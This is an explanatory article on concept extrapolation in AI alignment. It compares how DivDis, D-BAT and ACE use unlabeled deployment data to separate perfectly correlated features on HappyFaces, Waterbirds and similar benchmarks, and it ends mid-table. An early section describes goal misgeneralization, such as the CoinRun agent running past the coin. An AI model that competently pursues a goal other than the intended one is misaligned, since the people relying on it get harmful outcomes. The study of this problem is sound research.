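# Do concept extrapolation methods depend on unlabeled data from the deployment distribution?

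## What is concept extrapolation, and where does unlabeled data enter?

Concept extrapolation means extending a concept, feature or goal that a machine learning system learned in one setting to settings where the training data no longer determine what it means. The idea comes from AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what people intend. The leading methods are DivDis, D-BAT and ACE. Each trains several classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) to agree on the labeled training data and disagree on a separate set of unlabeled examples. Researchers usually collect the unlabeled examples from the same conditions in which they will later test the system.

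### The HappyFaces benchmark

Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, released a set of images called HappyFaces in 2022 and explained its design in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Every image shows a face, smiling or not, with the word HAPPY or SAD written on it. In the labeled images, smiling faces always carry the word HAPPY and the others always carry SAD. A classifier that gets all of these right could be using either the expression or the word, and the labeled images can't show which.

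The difference appears only with an image such as an unsmiling face marked HAPPY. An ordinary neural network might well label it "happy", since the text is more prominent than the expression. That is a bad failure if the developers wanted an emotion detector, but it is correct if they wanted software that reads text.

The *source distribution* is the population the labeled training examples come from, including how often each kind of example occurs. The *target distribution*, or deployment distribution, is the population the system is used or tested on. In HappyFaces, the source distribution contains two of the four possible combinations of face and word, while the test images contain all four in equal numbers.

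The labeled images have a *complete spurious correlation*, meaning that an unintended feature predicts the label perfectly, so the labels don't show which feature was intended. Which feature counts as spurious depends on what the developers wanted, and the word and the expression swap roles when the goal changes. In most earlier research, the correlation is incomplete. In Waterbirds, a well-known set of bird pictures, waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land, but the labeled data include exceptions. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) points out that most earlier work relies on such exceptions and gives them extra weight in training. That approach can't be used on HappyFaces because its labeled data include no exceptions.

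An input is *cross-type* if the intended and unintended features give different answers, as in a smiling face with SAD or an unsmiling face with HAPPY. The *mix rate* of a set of images is the share that are cross-type. It is 0% for the labeled images and 50% for the test images. HappyFaces also has an unlabeled set with all four combinations, at a mix rate that the experimenters vary. An algorithm may train on these images but isn't told which combination each one shows.

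The algorithm must use the labeled and unlabeled images to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, without being told that these are the relevant features. Two identical classifiers that both responded to the word would be right about every word in the test and about half of the expressions, an average of 75%, so only scores above that level mean much. Aligned AI set two benchmarks to beat: the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test images right, and average performance as the mix rate of the unlabeled set runs from 0% to 30%. Success at low mix rates counts for more because an algorithm that needs only a few cross-type images to separate the features is more impressive than one that needs many.

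A person then chooses between the two classifiers by giving the correct label for one cross-type image, a step that researchers call *disambiguation*. If the correct label for the unsmiling face marked HAPPY is "sad", the person knows which classifier to use for every other image on which the two differ. Before this choice, the classifiers are *candidate hypotheses*, meaning rules that all fit the labeled data. When several of them share one neural network, researchers call them "heads".

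### Model splintering and goal misgeneralization

Stuart Armstrong, the Aligned AI researcher behind much of this work, uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when the features underlying a definition or a goal break down. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) illustrate it with death in *Concept Extrapolation*. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. Medicine then made it possible for a patient whose heart had stopped to be walking about the next day. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues hold that every human concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features, and that its label stops fitting well when those features no longer occur together. Concept extrapolation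 is their name for extending the concept to the new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. For death, this meant adopting a definition based on the brain.

Without this repair, a system can show *goal misgeneralization*, in which it stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, and the agent still moved through the level skillfully but ran past the coin to the right-hand end. They suggest that this might be more dangerous than a failure of capabilities, which would only make the agent play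 badly, because a competent agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states. Their account covers reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues extended the definition to any kind of learning in which the system has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior in the test fits some other goal. This wider definition includes a HappyFaces classifier that responds to the wrong feature.

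Making an agent more capable does not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. If the reward model has a systematic bias, a better world model only lets the agent plan more competently toward the wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to predict an agent's behavior outside the training distribution from the way it was trained. It covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 environments outside that distribution. In games, the counterpart to the cross-type image is the "distinguishing level" of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), where the true goal and a stand-in for it call for different behavior.

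### A broad definition and a formal one

Armstrong defines concept extrapolation very broadly. In the introduction to his collection of posts, *Concept Extrapolation*, he describes it as the skill of taking a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. The new situation may be so extreme that the original concept hardly makes sense there. His example is defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields. He argues that key concepts will need extending whether or not anyone plans for it, because training data are always insufficient.

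In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, Armstrong placed the possible cases on a continuum. At one end is a car in a new color, which is obviously still a car. At the other end are changes in the basic description of reality. Some concepts have one clear successor after such a change, and Armstrong sees a definite continuity between energy before relativity and energy after it. Temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the felt sense of hot and cold. The definition of concept extrapolation doesn't mention examples from the new situation. It also gives no way to measure success, and much depends on how "safely" is interpreted.

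Daniels and colleagues, with Armstrong among them, give a definition that researchers can test. Let $X$ be the set of possible inputs and $Y$ the set of labels. A human concept is a function $C: X \to Y$ that assigns each input its right label. The source distribution $p_S(x,y)$ supplies inputs together with labels, and on this distribution the labels match the concept perfectly (the correlation between $C(x)$ and $y$ is 1). The target distribution $p_T(x)$ supplies inputs alone. Concept extrapolation is then the problem of producing a classifier $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, that reproduces $C$ on $p_T$ using only labeled instances from $p_S$ and unlabeled instances from $p_T$. A good solution makes this error small:

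$$\epsilon_T^C(\theta) = \Pr_{x \sim p_T}\big[\, C(x) \neq \arg\max_y p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The formula measures how often the label that the classifier rates most probable differs from the label that the human concept would give, on inputs drawn from the target distribution.

The developers cannot compute this number, because the target inputs come without labels. They can compute the error on the source data, but that may be a very poor guide. Suppose the intended concept in HappyFaces is the expression and the classifier responds only to the word. Its error is zero on the source distribution, but on the target distribution it equals the mix rate, which is 50% for the test images.

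The same notation can describe complete spurious correlation among several concepts $C_1, \dots, C_F$, where $C_1$ is the intended one. Every pair of concepts has correlation 1 on the source distribution and below 1 on the target distribution, so no amount of labeled source data can single out $C_1$. Daniels and colleagues therefore set an intermediate goal, *diverse generalization*, which is to train $F$ classifiers, one for each concept, and keep the sum of their errors on the target distribution small. A small amount of labeled target data can then identify the classifier that matches $C_1$. They define the mix rate $r$ as the probability that at least two of the concepts disagree on an input from $p_T$. For two concepts, this is the same as the HappyFaces definition.

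Unlabeled data indicate which features can vary separately, and so which candidate rules are worth building. Armstrong explained this on AXRP with an even simpler task, which uses images of handwritten digits stacked in pairs. A zero above a zero is labeled "zero", and a one above a one is labeled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of a zero would also distinguish the two classes, as would hundreds of other fragments, and each gives a different rule for new images. Unlabeled images with a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, show that the top and bottom digits can vary separately. If the unlabeled images instead combined the left half of one digit with the right half of another, a different pair of features would become the useful one. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE are training procedures that use this idea in different ways.

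### What data the learner may use

Machine learning researchers had named several related problems before the term "concept extrapolation" came into use. All but one involve a gap between source and target distributions, and they differ mainly in what data the learner gets and when.

The strictest setting is *domain generalization*. The learner gets labeled data from several source domains, such as photographs, sketches and paintings of the same objects, but no data from the test domain. It has to assume that some regularity holds across all the domains, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) explain in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. *Domain adaptation* is less strict because the learner also gets unlabeled samples from the test domain during training, though still no labels from it.

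In *transductive learning*, an older setting that Vladimir Vapnik formulated in 1982, the learner receives a particular set of unlabeled inputs in advance and has to label only those. Vapnik argued that it makes little sense to work out a general rule when only certain known points need labels. Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir (2011), in *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms*, note that no formal result shows transduction to be easier than learning a general rule, though they find it plausible that the test points carry useful information. In both of the settings they take from Vapnik, the labeled and unlabeled points come from the same pool or the same distribution, so transduction by itself involves no distribution shift.

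In *test-time adaptation*, developers train a system on source data alone, and the system adapts to unlabeled target inputs while making predictions about them. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, present it as a way to combine the benefits of domain adaptation and domain generalization. The category is loosely defined in practice. One variant adapts a trained source model to the entire unlabeled target set before making any predictions, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) classes it as transductive. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), keeping the source data and processing the target data offline make the system more stable, while adapting to a continuous stream raises the risk of drift.

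| Setting | Data available in training | When target inputs become available | What the learner must answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalization | Labeled data from several source domains | Only when it must answer | Inputs from an unseen domain |
| Domain adaptation | Labeled source data and unlabeled target samples | During training | Inputs from the target distribution |
| Transductive learning | Labeled data and the exact inputs that need answers | Before or during training | Those inputs only |
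| Test-time adaptation | Labeled source data | During use, singly or in batches | The inputs as they arrive |
| Concept extrapolation as Daniels and colleagues define it | Labeled source data and unlabeled target samples | During training | Inputs from the target distribution |

The last row has the same entries as the row for domain adaptation, so in terms of data access, the formal version of concept extrapolation is a kind of domain adaptation. It focuses on the hard case in which the labeled data fit several concepts equally well. It is not strictly transductive, because the error is averaged over the whole target distribution rather than a fixed list of inputs. HappyFaces nearly fits the formal definition, except that its unlabeled and test images contain the same kinds of picture in different proportions. Armstrong's broad definition has no row because it covers any new situation, including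 those that no one has sampled. Whether "extrapolation" is the right word for the formal version is disputed.

The example of death and the stopped heart shows that the two definitions differ on whether a learner needs unlabeled data. Under the formal definition, a learner in 1900 would have needed unlabeled cases of patients who recovered after their hearts stopped on the operating table, whereas under the broad one it should have coped without them. Franklin and colleagues partly support the need for data, since they call retraining on new data during deployment essential to concept extrapolation. Aligned AI says its ultimate aim for HappyFaces is a method that can detect an ambiguity from a single image, or even from a hypothetical image that the system has predicted.

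Do existing methods need unlabeled data from the deployment distribution, or does such data only make the experiments convenient? If the methods do need this data, how closely must the samples resemble what the system will encounter, and what can the methods do in situations no one has sampled?

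## How do the methods use the unlabeled samples?

At each training step, DivDis, D-BAT and ACE draw one batch of labeled images and one batch of unlabeled images. They use the labeled batch to compute an ordinary classification loss, which falls as each candidate hypothesis gets more of the labels right. They use the unlabeled batch to compute a second loss, which depends only on how the candidates' predictions compare with each other.

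Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, write the DivDis and D-BAT objectives in a common form. For $K$ candidates $h_1, \dots, h_K$, training minimizes

$$\sum_{i} L_S(h_i) + \frac{\alpha}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} A_U(h_i, h_j)$$

Here $L_S(h_i)$ is the loss of candidate $i$ on the labeled data, $A_U(h_i,h_j)$ measures how much two candidates agree on the unlabeled set $U$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty for agreement. ACE also adds a labeled loss to an unlabeled one, but its unlabeled loss applies to only some of the images. The methods differ mainly in what they use in place of $A_U$.

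Suppose 100 unlabeled HappyFaces images have a mix rate of 10%: 45 smiling faces with HAPPY, 45 unsmiling faces with SAD, five unsmiling faces with HAPPY and five smiling faces with SAD. In the first 90, the expression matches the word, as it does in the labeled images. A perfect pair of classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, would give the same answer on those 90 and different answers on the other ten. Ideally, this pair would also get the lowest possible unlabeled loss.

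### D-BAT: disagreement on every sample

In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) derive D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) from a worst-case argument. Suppose developers have a model $h_1$ that fits the labeled data, and they want to know how badly it might do on the target distribution, where they have no labels. If some classifier is right on both distributions, it must be one of the classifiers that fit the labeled data. The target error of $h_1$ therefore can't be larger than its disagreement with whichever of those classifiers differs from it most on the target distribution. D-BAT tries to find that classifier and keeps it as a second candidate.

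Training begins with $h_1$ alone, on labeled data, in the ordinary way. The program then holds $h_1$ fixed and trains a separate network $h_2$ on the labeled loss plus $\alpha$ times an agreement penalty. For an unlabeled image $\tilde{x}$ and two classes, the penalty is

$$A_{\tilde{x}}(h_1,h_2) = -\log\left(p_1^{(0)}\, p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)}\, p_2^{(0)}\right)$$

where $p_1^{(0)}$ is the probability that $h_1$ gives to class 0 for this image, and so on. The sum in brackets is the chance that the two models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both are 99% sure of the same label, the penalty is about 3.9. If they are 99% sure of opposite labels, it is about 0.02. With more than two classes, the program takes the class that one model predicts and lumps all the others together. A third model would train against both of its predecessors.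 The output is a set of complete networks that share no parts.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training the models simultaneously. They found that this was unstable and tended to produce more complicated classifiers and lose the simple one that ordinary training finds. They wanted to keep the simple classifier because nobody knows in advance whether the simplest feature is spurious.

Because the models are trained in sequence, the result depends heavily on what $h_1$ has learned. If $h_1$ uses a blend of word and expression, a second model trained to contradict it won't cleanly learn either one. Daniels and colleagues found signs of this problem on Waterbirds. When both D-BAT models were trained on the bird labels, accuracy for bird type averaged 60.2%. When the first model was trained on background labels instead, that accuracy rose to 89.6%. They suggest that the first model had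 then learned a cleaner concept of the background, which gave the second a definite concept to disagree with.

In the HappyFaces example, the penalty pushes $h_2$ to contradict $h_1$ on all 100 images. This helps on the ten cross-type images, because if $h_1$ uses the word, $h_2$ can contradict it by using the expression and still fit the labeled images. On the 90 matched images, the penalty conflicts with the loss on the labeled images, because $h_2$ has to agree with the labels on images of this kind.

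A short calculation shows how the conflict comes out. Assume that $h_1$ is certain and correct on matched images, that $h_2$ gives probability $q$ to the same answer, and that $h_2$ can't tell a labeled matched image from an unlabeled one. If each loss is an average over its batch, the part that depends on $q$ is

$$-\log q - 0.9\,\alpha \log(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $q = 1/(1 + 0.9\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the second model ends up only 53% sure of answers that the labeled data settle completely. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 92% sure, and with $\alpha = 0.01$ it is 99% sure. Above $\alpha \approx 1.1$ it starts getting matched images wrong.

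Pagliardini and colleagues saw the same conflict in practice. Their best values of $\alpha$ ranged from 1 to 0.000001, and they advise small values when the unlabeled data are close to the training data, since strong disagreement can force the second model into errors. Their proof that D-BAT learns a second feature avoids the conflict by assuming unlabeled data on which the two features always predict different labels.

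The conflict also disappears, in a much less useful way, if $h_2$ can tell the two sets of images apart. If the unlabeled photographs are slightly darker, for example, the model could give the right answers on bright images and contrary answers on dark ones without learning anything about expressions. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails to produce diverse features when it is easier to tell the two datasets apart than to learn such features.

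### DivDis: statistical independence

DivDis, from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), aims for candidate classifiers that are statistically independent, meaning that one candidate's answer doesn't help in guessing the other's. Lee, Yao and Finn considered simply requiring different answers, but saw that a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every unlabeled image while using the same feature. For example, a classifier that answers "sad" whenever the word is HAPPY still depends entirely on the word.

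All the candidates are heads on a single network, and they train together. The program computes the labeled loss for each head, passes the unlabeled batch through all of them, and then computes the *mutual information* between each pair of heads:

$$L_{MI}(f_i,f_j) = D_{KL}\big(p(\hat{y}_i,\hat{y}_j)\,\|\,p(\hat{y}_i)\otimes p(\hat{y}_j)\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer of head $f_i$ on an unlabeled image. The joint distribution $p(\hat{y}_i,\hat{y}_j)$ gives the share of images that receive each combination of answers. The product $p(\hat{y}_i)\otimes p(\hat{y}_j)$ gives what those shares would be if the heads' answers were independent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same.

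With two classes, this means filling in a two-by-two table for the batch with averages of the heads' predicted probabilities. The loss depends only on these averages, so two pairs of heads can disagree on entirely different images and still have the same loss.

There is a trivial way to be independent, which is to give every image the same answer. A head that calls all 100 images "happy" has zero mutual information with anything. DivDis discourages this with an optional label-balance regularizer:

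$$L_{reg}(f_i) = D_{KL}\big(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

It compares the head's overall share of each answer with $p(y)$, the shares that the developers expect, which they can copy from the source data if they think the balance is similar. If they expect half the images to be happy, the head that always answers "happy" gets a penalty of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The full objective is

$$\sum_i L_{xent}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} L_{MI}(f_i,f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i L_{reg}(f_i)$$

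where $L_{xent}$ is the cross-entropy on labeled images (the usual classification loss) and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights that the developers choose. Lee and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 10 on several image tasks and to 1,000 on a language task. A step takes roughly twice the time and memory of ordinary training, since there are two batches to process. On a toy problem with points in a plane, the two heads started out nearly identical while the labeled loss fell. After about 100 iterations they moved apart, and one came to use the horizontal position and the other the vertical.

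For the 100 HappyFaces images, a perfect pair of heads would both classify 45 as happy and 45 as sad, with five images in each of the table's other two cells. Their answers would be far from independent, since either head's answer would predict the other's 90% of the time. With balanced labels and confident answers, independence requires 25 images in every cell, and therefore 50 disagreements. The cross-type images provide only ten, so the other 40 must come from the 90 matched images, where the labeled loss works against disagreement, much as it does in D-BAT.

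The figure of 50 depends on the balance of labels. If each feature gave only 20 of the 100 images the label "happy", and the two sets of labels were independent, they would differ on $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of the images.

A head can also reduce mutual information by becoming less confident, without changing its top answer on any image. If one head gave both labels 50% on every image, the mutual information loss would be zero. The labeled loss discourages this on matched images, but DivDis has no term that rewards confident answers on unlabeled ones. Daniels and colleagues link the lack of such a term to DivDis's relatively poor combined accuracy on the two concepts in more realistic datasets.

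Pagliardini and colleagues go further and argue that mutual information is the wrong measure. In their test on a two-dimensional problem with two candidate features, minimizing mutual information produced a diagonal boundary that mixed the features, whereas maximizing disagreement produced the correct second feature. But every unlabeled point in that test was cross-type, so a perfect pair gives opposite answers on all of them, which makes its mutual information as high as possible. In Lee and colleagues' version, the unlabeled points cover all four quadrants evenly, so half are cross-type and a perfect pair is independent.

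The D-BAT and DivDis teams each tested their loss on unlabeled data that suited it. For a similar problem, Benoit and colleagues proved that D-BAT recovers the true boundary at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%, using a sequential version of DivDis to match D-BAT's training order. On real images, both methods lose accuracy as the mix rate moves away from those values.

### ACE: disagreement on the likeliest few

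ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, encourages its heads to disagree on only a minority of the unlabeled images. The developers first choose a *mix rate lower bound* $\bar{r}$, the smallest share of cross-type images they are willing to assume. By default, ACE divides this bound evenly between the possible directions of disagreement. With two heads, there are two directions, since head 1 can predict "sad" while head 2 predicts "happy", or the reverse. A bound of 0.1 then gives 0.05 for each direction, or five images out of 100.

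For every unlabeled image and each direction $g$, the program multiplies the probabilities that the heads give to the answers in question. Early in training, both heads might lean toward the word, but not equally. Say that for an unsmiling face marked HAPPY, head 1 gives "happy" 70% and head 2 gives it 90%. The score for "sad" from head 1 and "happy" from head 2 is $0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.27$. For a smiling face marked HAPPY, where both heads give "happy" 98%, the score is about 0.02. The program ranks the images by score and takes the top five in each direction. It then treats the two conflicting answers as if they were correct labels, one for each head. Labels that a model generates for its own training are known as *pseudo-labels*. The loss on the unlabeled images is

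$$L_T = \sum_{g} \frac{\lambda_g}{k_g} \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k_g} \big[\ell(c_1^g \mid x_i,\theta_1) + \ell(c_2^g \mid x_i,\theta_2)\big]$$

where $k_g$ is the number of images to take for direction $g$, and $c_1^g$ and $c_2^g$ are the pseudo-labels for heads 1 and 2. The term $\ell(c \mid x_i,\theta)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the head with parameters $\theta$ gives to label $c$ on image $x_i$, and $\lambda_g$ is a weight. After each update, the program ranks the next batch afresh.

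In the example, the perfect pair ranks the ten cross-type images at the top and gets a loss close to zero. The 90 matched images don't enter the loss, so the heads aren't pushed to disagree about them. Daniels and colleagues proved that a perfect pair gets the lowest possible loss as long as the bound for each direction is no higher than the true share. If the developers had chosen 0.5, ACE would have taken 25 images in each direction and pushed the heads to disagree about 40 matched ones.

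The table compares the unlabeled losses on the 100 images. The losses use natural logarithms and $\lambda_g = 1$, and assume heads that always assign 99% probability to their answers.

| Method | Loss for a perfect pair | Lowest loss at this confidence | Disagreements needed for the lowest loss | How many fall on the 90 matched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 3.53 | 0.02 | 100 | 90 |
| DivDis | 0.33 | 0 | 50 | At least 40 |
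| ACE, bound of 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | At least 10 | None required |

The proof for ACE doesn't guarantee that training will find the perfect pair. The method builds on whatever small differences the heads start with. If a few blurred but matched faces get the highest scores at first, ACE will train the heads to disagree about blur. Daniels and colleagues list among the method's main limitations that the heads may learn to disagree based on unrelated features while still fitting the labeled data.

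Partly for this reason, the bound rises gradually. At time $t$, its value is

$$\bar{r}_t = \min\left(\tfrac{t}{\mathcal{T}}\,\bar{r},\ \bar{r}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the length of the ramp. If the ramp lasted five passes through the data, the example would begin with no forced disagreements, go on to one image in each direction, then two, and reach five at the end. The clearest cases come first, and by the time the program takes in doubtful ones the heads should rank them better. When Daniels and colleagues removed the schedule, ACE with a bound of 0.5 did much worse at low mix rates, while ACE with a bound of 0.1 lost only a little.

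Batching adds a complication that the proof does not address. On image data, Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 unlabeled images, so a bound of 0.05 per direction means pseudo-labeling three images per batch in each direction. If batches were drawn at random from a set like the one in the example, about 37% would contain fewer than three cross-type images of a given direction, and at least one matched image would then get a false pseudo-label. Setting the bound somewhat below the true mix rate makes such errors less likely.

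An even split between directions can also be wrong. In one of their datasets, built from celebrity photographs, 49 of every 50 cross-type images were of the same kind. For such data they used a variant that takes the highest scores regardless of direction. It did better than the even split on all three of their unbalanced datasets.

### Choosing among the candidates

None of these losses picks out the intended concept, so disambiguation is still to come. Lee and colleagues describe three ways of doing it.

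In *active querying*, the program finds the unlabeled images on which the heads' predictions differ most and asks a person to label them. It then keeps the head that classifies the most of these images correctly. One label was enough on a task whose images join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, although most of the DivDis experiments used 16. As Aligned AI points out, a label for one image also helps determine how to classify others.

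That is only true if the disagreement comes from the features that matter. Suppose one of DivDis's 40 extra disagreements is over a smiling face marked HAPPY, and the program requests a label for it. The correct label is "happy" whether the developers care about expressions or words. The label would show that one head was wrong about an ordinary image, but not which concept the developers intended.

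*Random querying* uses labels for a random selection of target images. People can do the labeling in advance, but much of it is wasted on images where the heads agree. With a perfect pair and a mix rate of 10%, there is a 19% chance that 16 random labels include no cross-type image, and it takes 29 to bring the chance below 5%. Lee and colleagues also give a general guarantee. To pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

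$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels, where $\Delta$ is the gap in target error between the best head and the next best. For two heads and a 5% risk of choosing wrongly, this comes to about 35 labels if the error rates are 50 percentage points apart and nearly 900 if they are ten points apart. The guarantee holds for any pattern of errors, which is why it asks for far more than 29 in the easy case.

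Both kinds of querying need labels from the target distribution, as well as the unlabeled samples used to train the heads. Lee and colleagues reply that earlier methods also used labeled target data to tune their settings. This is a fair point about the comparison, but querying still needs the labels.

The remaining option, which needs no target labels, uses Grad-CAM to produce a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect a head's answer. On the digit-and-vehicle task, both heads gave the same label to a source image, but one map highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle. A person who knows that the label should depend on the vehicle can choose the right head from that one image. For HappyFaces, the maps would presumably highlight the mouth and the text. The approach depends on someone recognizing the intended feature, and would be harder to use where two features occupy the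 same part of the image.

D-BAT and ACE also need outside information. Pagliardini and colleagues either chose the better of their two models by its accuracy on labeled validation data or averaged the models' predictions. In their artificial datasets, the spurious feature was random in the validation data, so these labels served the same purpose as random queries. Daniels and colleagues used test labels to match heads to concepts when they scored ACE, although they tuned its settings without target labels.

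Later work has made the choice less abrupt. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, keep all the heads and change how much each one counts. Their method, HyRe, gives head $k$ the weight

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(-L_k)}{\sum_j \exp(-L_j)}$$

where $L_k$ is its total loss on a few labeled target examples. If the loss is a count of errors, one label makes a head that got it right count 2.7 times as much as a head that got it wrong, and after five such labels the ratio is 148 to 1. They applied HyRe to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. With 100 heads and between one and five labeled examples, it raised accuracy by 20% across 32 tasks that called for adapting to particular preferences.

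HyRe trains its heads without unlabeled target samples and relies on random differences between the heads for variety. It still needs target labels, and it can't recover a target behavior that its heads can't represent in combination. DivDis and D-BAT have the same limit. Benoit and colleagues write that the second stage cannot make up for a missing hypothesis, and they consider producing the candidates the most critical part of the process.

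### The DivDis result on Waterbirds

Lee and colleagues made Waterbirds-CC, a harder version of Waterbirds, by removing 240 of the 4,795 labeled training images so that only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land remained. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, a classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks and 7.0% for a single network with ordinary training.

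The gain came mainly from training the heads to predict independently on unlabeled images, not from better selection. When Lee and colleagues applied their disambiguation step to the ordinary ensemble, its score rose only to 36.0%, since neither network had learned to identify the birds independently of the background. The regularizer wasn't essential either, as DivDis still scored 77.5% without it.

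Those images were the benchmark's target validation set. Pagliardini and colleagues, who used the same set for D-BAT, note that it comes from the same distribution as the test data and shows half of each kind of bird on each background. Its mix rate is therefore about 50%, the value at which DivDis works best. The 82.4% result is good evidence that DivDis can separate two perfectly correlated features when it has well-mixed samples of the test conditions and a few labels.

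In 2025, Daniels and colleagues tested whether both heads learn something recognizable. They ran the methods on the original Waterbirds, with the exceptions left in and only bird labels available. DivDis classified birds with 91.0% accuracy, but its other head classified backgrounds with only 72.9%. ACE with a bound of 0.5 reached 92.8% for birds and 90.7% for backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy for birds was similar, at 67.7% for DivDis and 70.9% for ACE.

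## How much do results depend on which samples are supplied, and how many?

DivDis reached 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC using unlabeled images, about half of which were cross-type. The benchmark set that proportion. Developers who collect images from a new setting get whatever proportion occurs there, and they don't know what it is because the images have no labels.

Benoit and colleagues tested how much the mix rate of the unlabeled data affects DivDis and D-BAT. They varied the mix rate while keeping the labeled data fixed, first in a task simple enough to solve on paper and then with images.

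### A two-dimensional task

The inputs are points in a square centered on the origin. Labeled points come only from the top left quarter, where the label is 0, and the bottom right quarter, where it is 1. The intended rule is that points right of center get a 1. The rule that points below center get a 1 fits the labeled data equally well, and Benoit and colleagues assume the first model learns this unintended rule. Points in the other two quarters are cross-type. Every candidate is a straight line through the center, so the only unknown is the angle of the second model's line.

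Their Proposition 1 covers two mix rates. At 100%, all the unlabeled points lie in the two cross-type quarters. D-BAT finds the intended rule, a vertical line, because no other line both fits the labels and contradicts the first model on every unlabeled point. The sequential version of DivDis finds a diagonal line, because statistical independence requires the two models to agree on half of the unlabeled points.

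At 50%, the unlabeled points cover the whole square evenly, and the results swap. DivDis now finds the vertical line, while D-BAT's second model becomes the exact reverse of the first and gets every labeled point wrong. The proof assumes that both models are completely certain, which makes D-BAT's penalty infinite at any unlabeled point where they agree, so no choice of the weight $\alpha$ can offset it. In theory, D-BAT fails in this way whenever the unlabeled set includes any region of matched points.

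The DivDis error changes gradually, and its size follows from the independence requirement. Let $r$ be the mix rate, somewhere between 50% and 100%. The second model has to agree with the first on half of the unlabeled points. It already agrees on the matched ones, whose share is $1-r$, so the remaining agreement has to come from cross-type points, where agreeing with the first model is a mistake. The share of cross-type points that it gets wrong is therefore

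$$\frac{\tfrac12-(1-r)}{r} = 1-\frac{1}{2r}$$

To be independent, the two models must agree on half of the unmatched points at a mix rate of 100%, a third at 75% and none at 50%. Below 50%, the matched points alone exceed the permitted amount of agreement, so the second model can reach independence only by contradicting answers that the labeled data determine. The proposition doesn't cover mix rates below 50%, although a new situation would often start in that range.

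Benoit and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on 500 labeled and 5,000 unlabeled points. Real classifiers are never completely certain, so D-BAT's line turned gradually away from the correct position as the mix rate fell, instead of jumping suddenly as the proof predicts. A small neural network showed the same pattern. Benoit and colleagues have no proof for the standard version of DivDis, which trains its heads together, but in their experiments it recovered both rules at a mix rate of 50% and missed the intended one at 100%.

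### The same test with images

For the image test, Benoit and colleagues used MNIST-CIFAR, in which each image joins a handwritten zero or one to a photograph of a car or truck. In the labeled images, zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks. The intended feature is the vehicle. The test set contains equal numbers of all four combinations, and the score is the accuracy of the better candidate.

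D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 100%, and both versions of DivDis did best at 50%. At other mix rates, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. Results were similar on a second dataset, which pairs the digits with pictures of clothing. The original experiments on images of this kind had used unlabeled sets in which digit and vehicle were uncorrelated. That is a mix rate of 50%, which is ideal for DivDis but not for D-BAT. In those experiments, Lee and colleagues reported over 75% accuracy for DivDis, and Pagliardini and colleagues reported 73.3% for D-BAT.

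As the mix rate approaches zero, both methods fall to chance. This is because when every unlabeled image repeats a combination from the labeled data, the digit rule and the vehicle rule give the same answers on all of them, so a loss that compares answers cannot separate the two rules.

Adjusting the weight on disagreement did not fix a poor mix rate. Benoit and colleagues chose the best weight separately for each mix rate, using labeled images with all four combinations, which most developers wouldn't have. Each method still worked best at its own particular mix rate and was less accurate at others.

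The drops were much smaller on CelebA-CC, a set of celebrity photographs in which the intended feature is hair color and the unintended one is gender. These are average test accuracies:

| Mix rate of the unlabeled photographs | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
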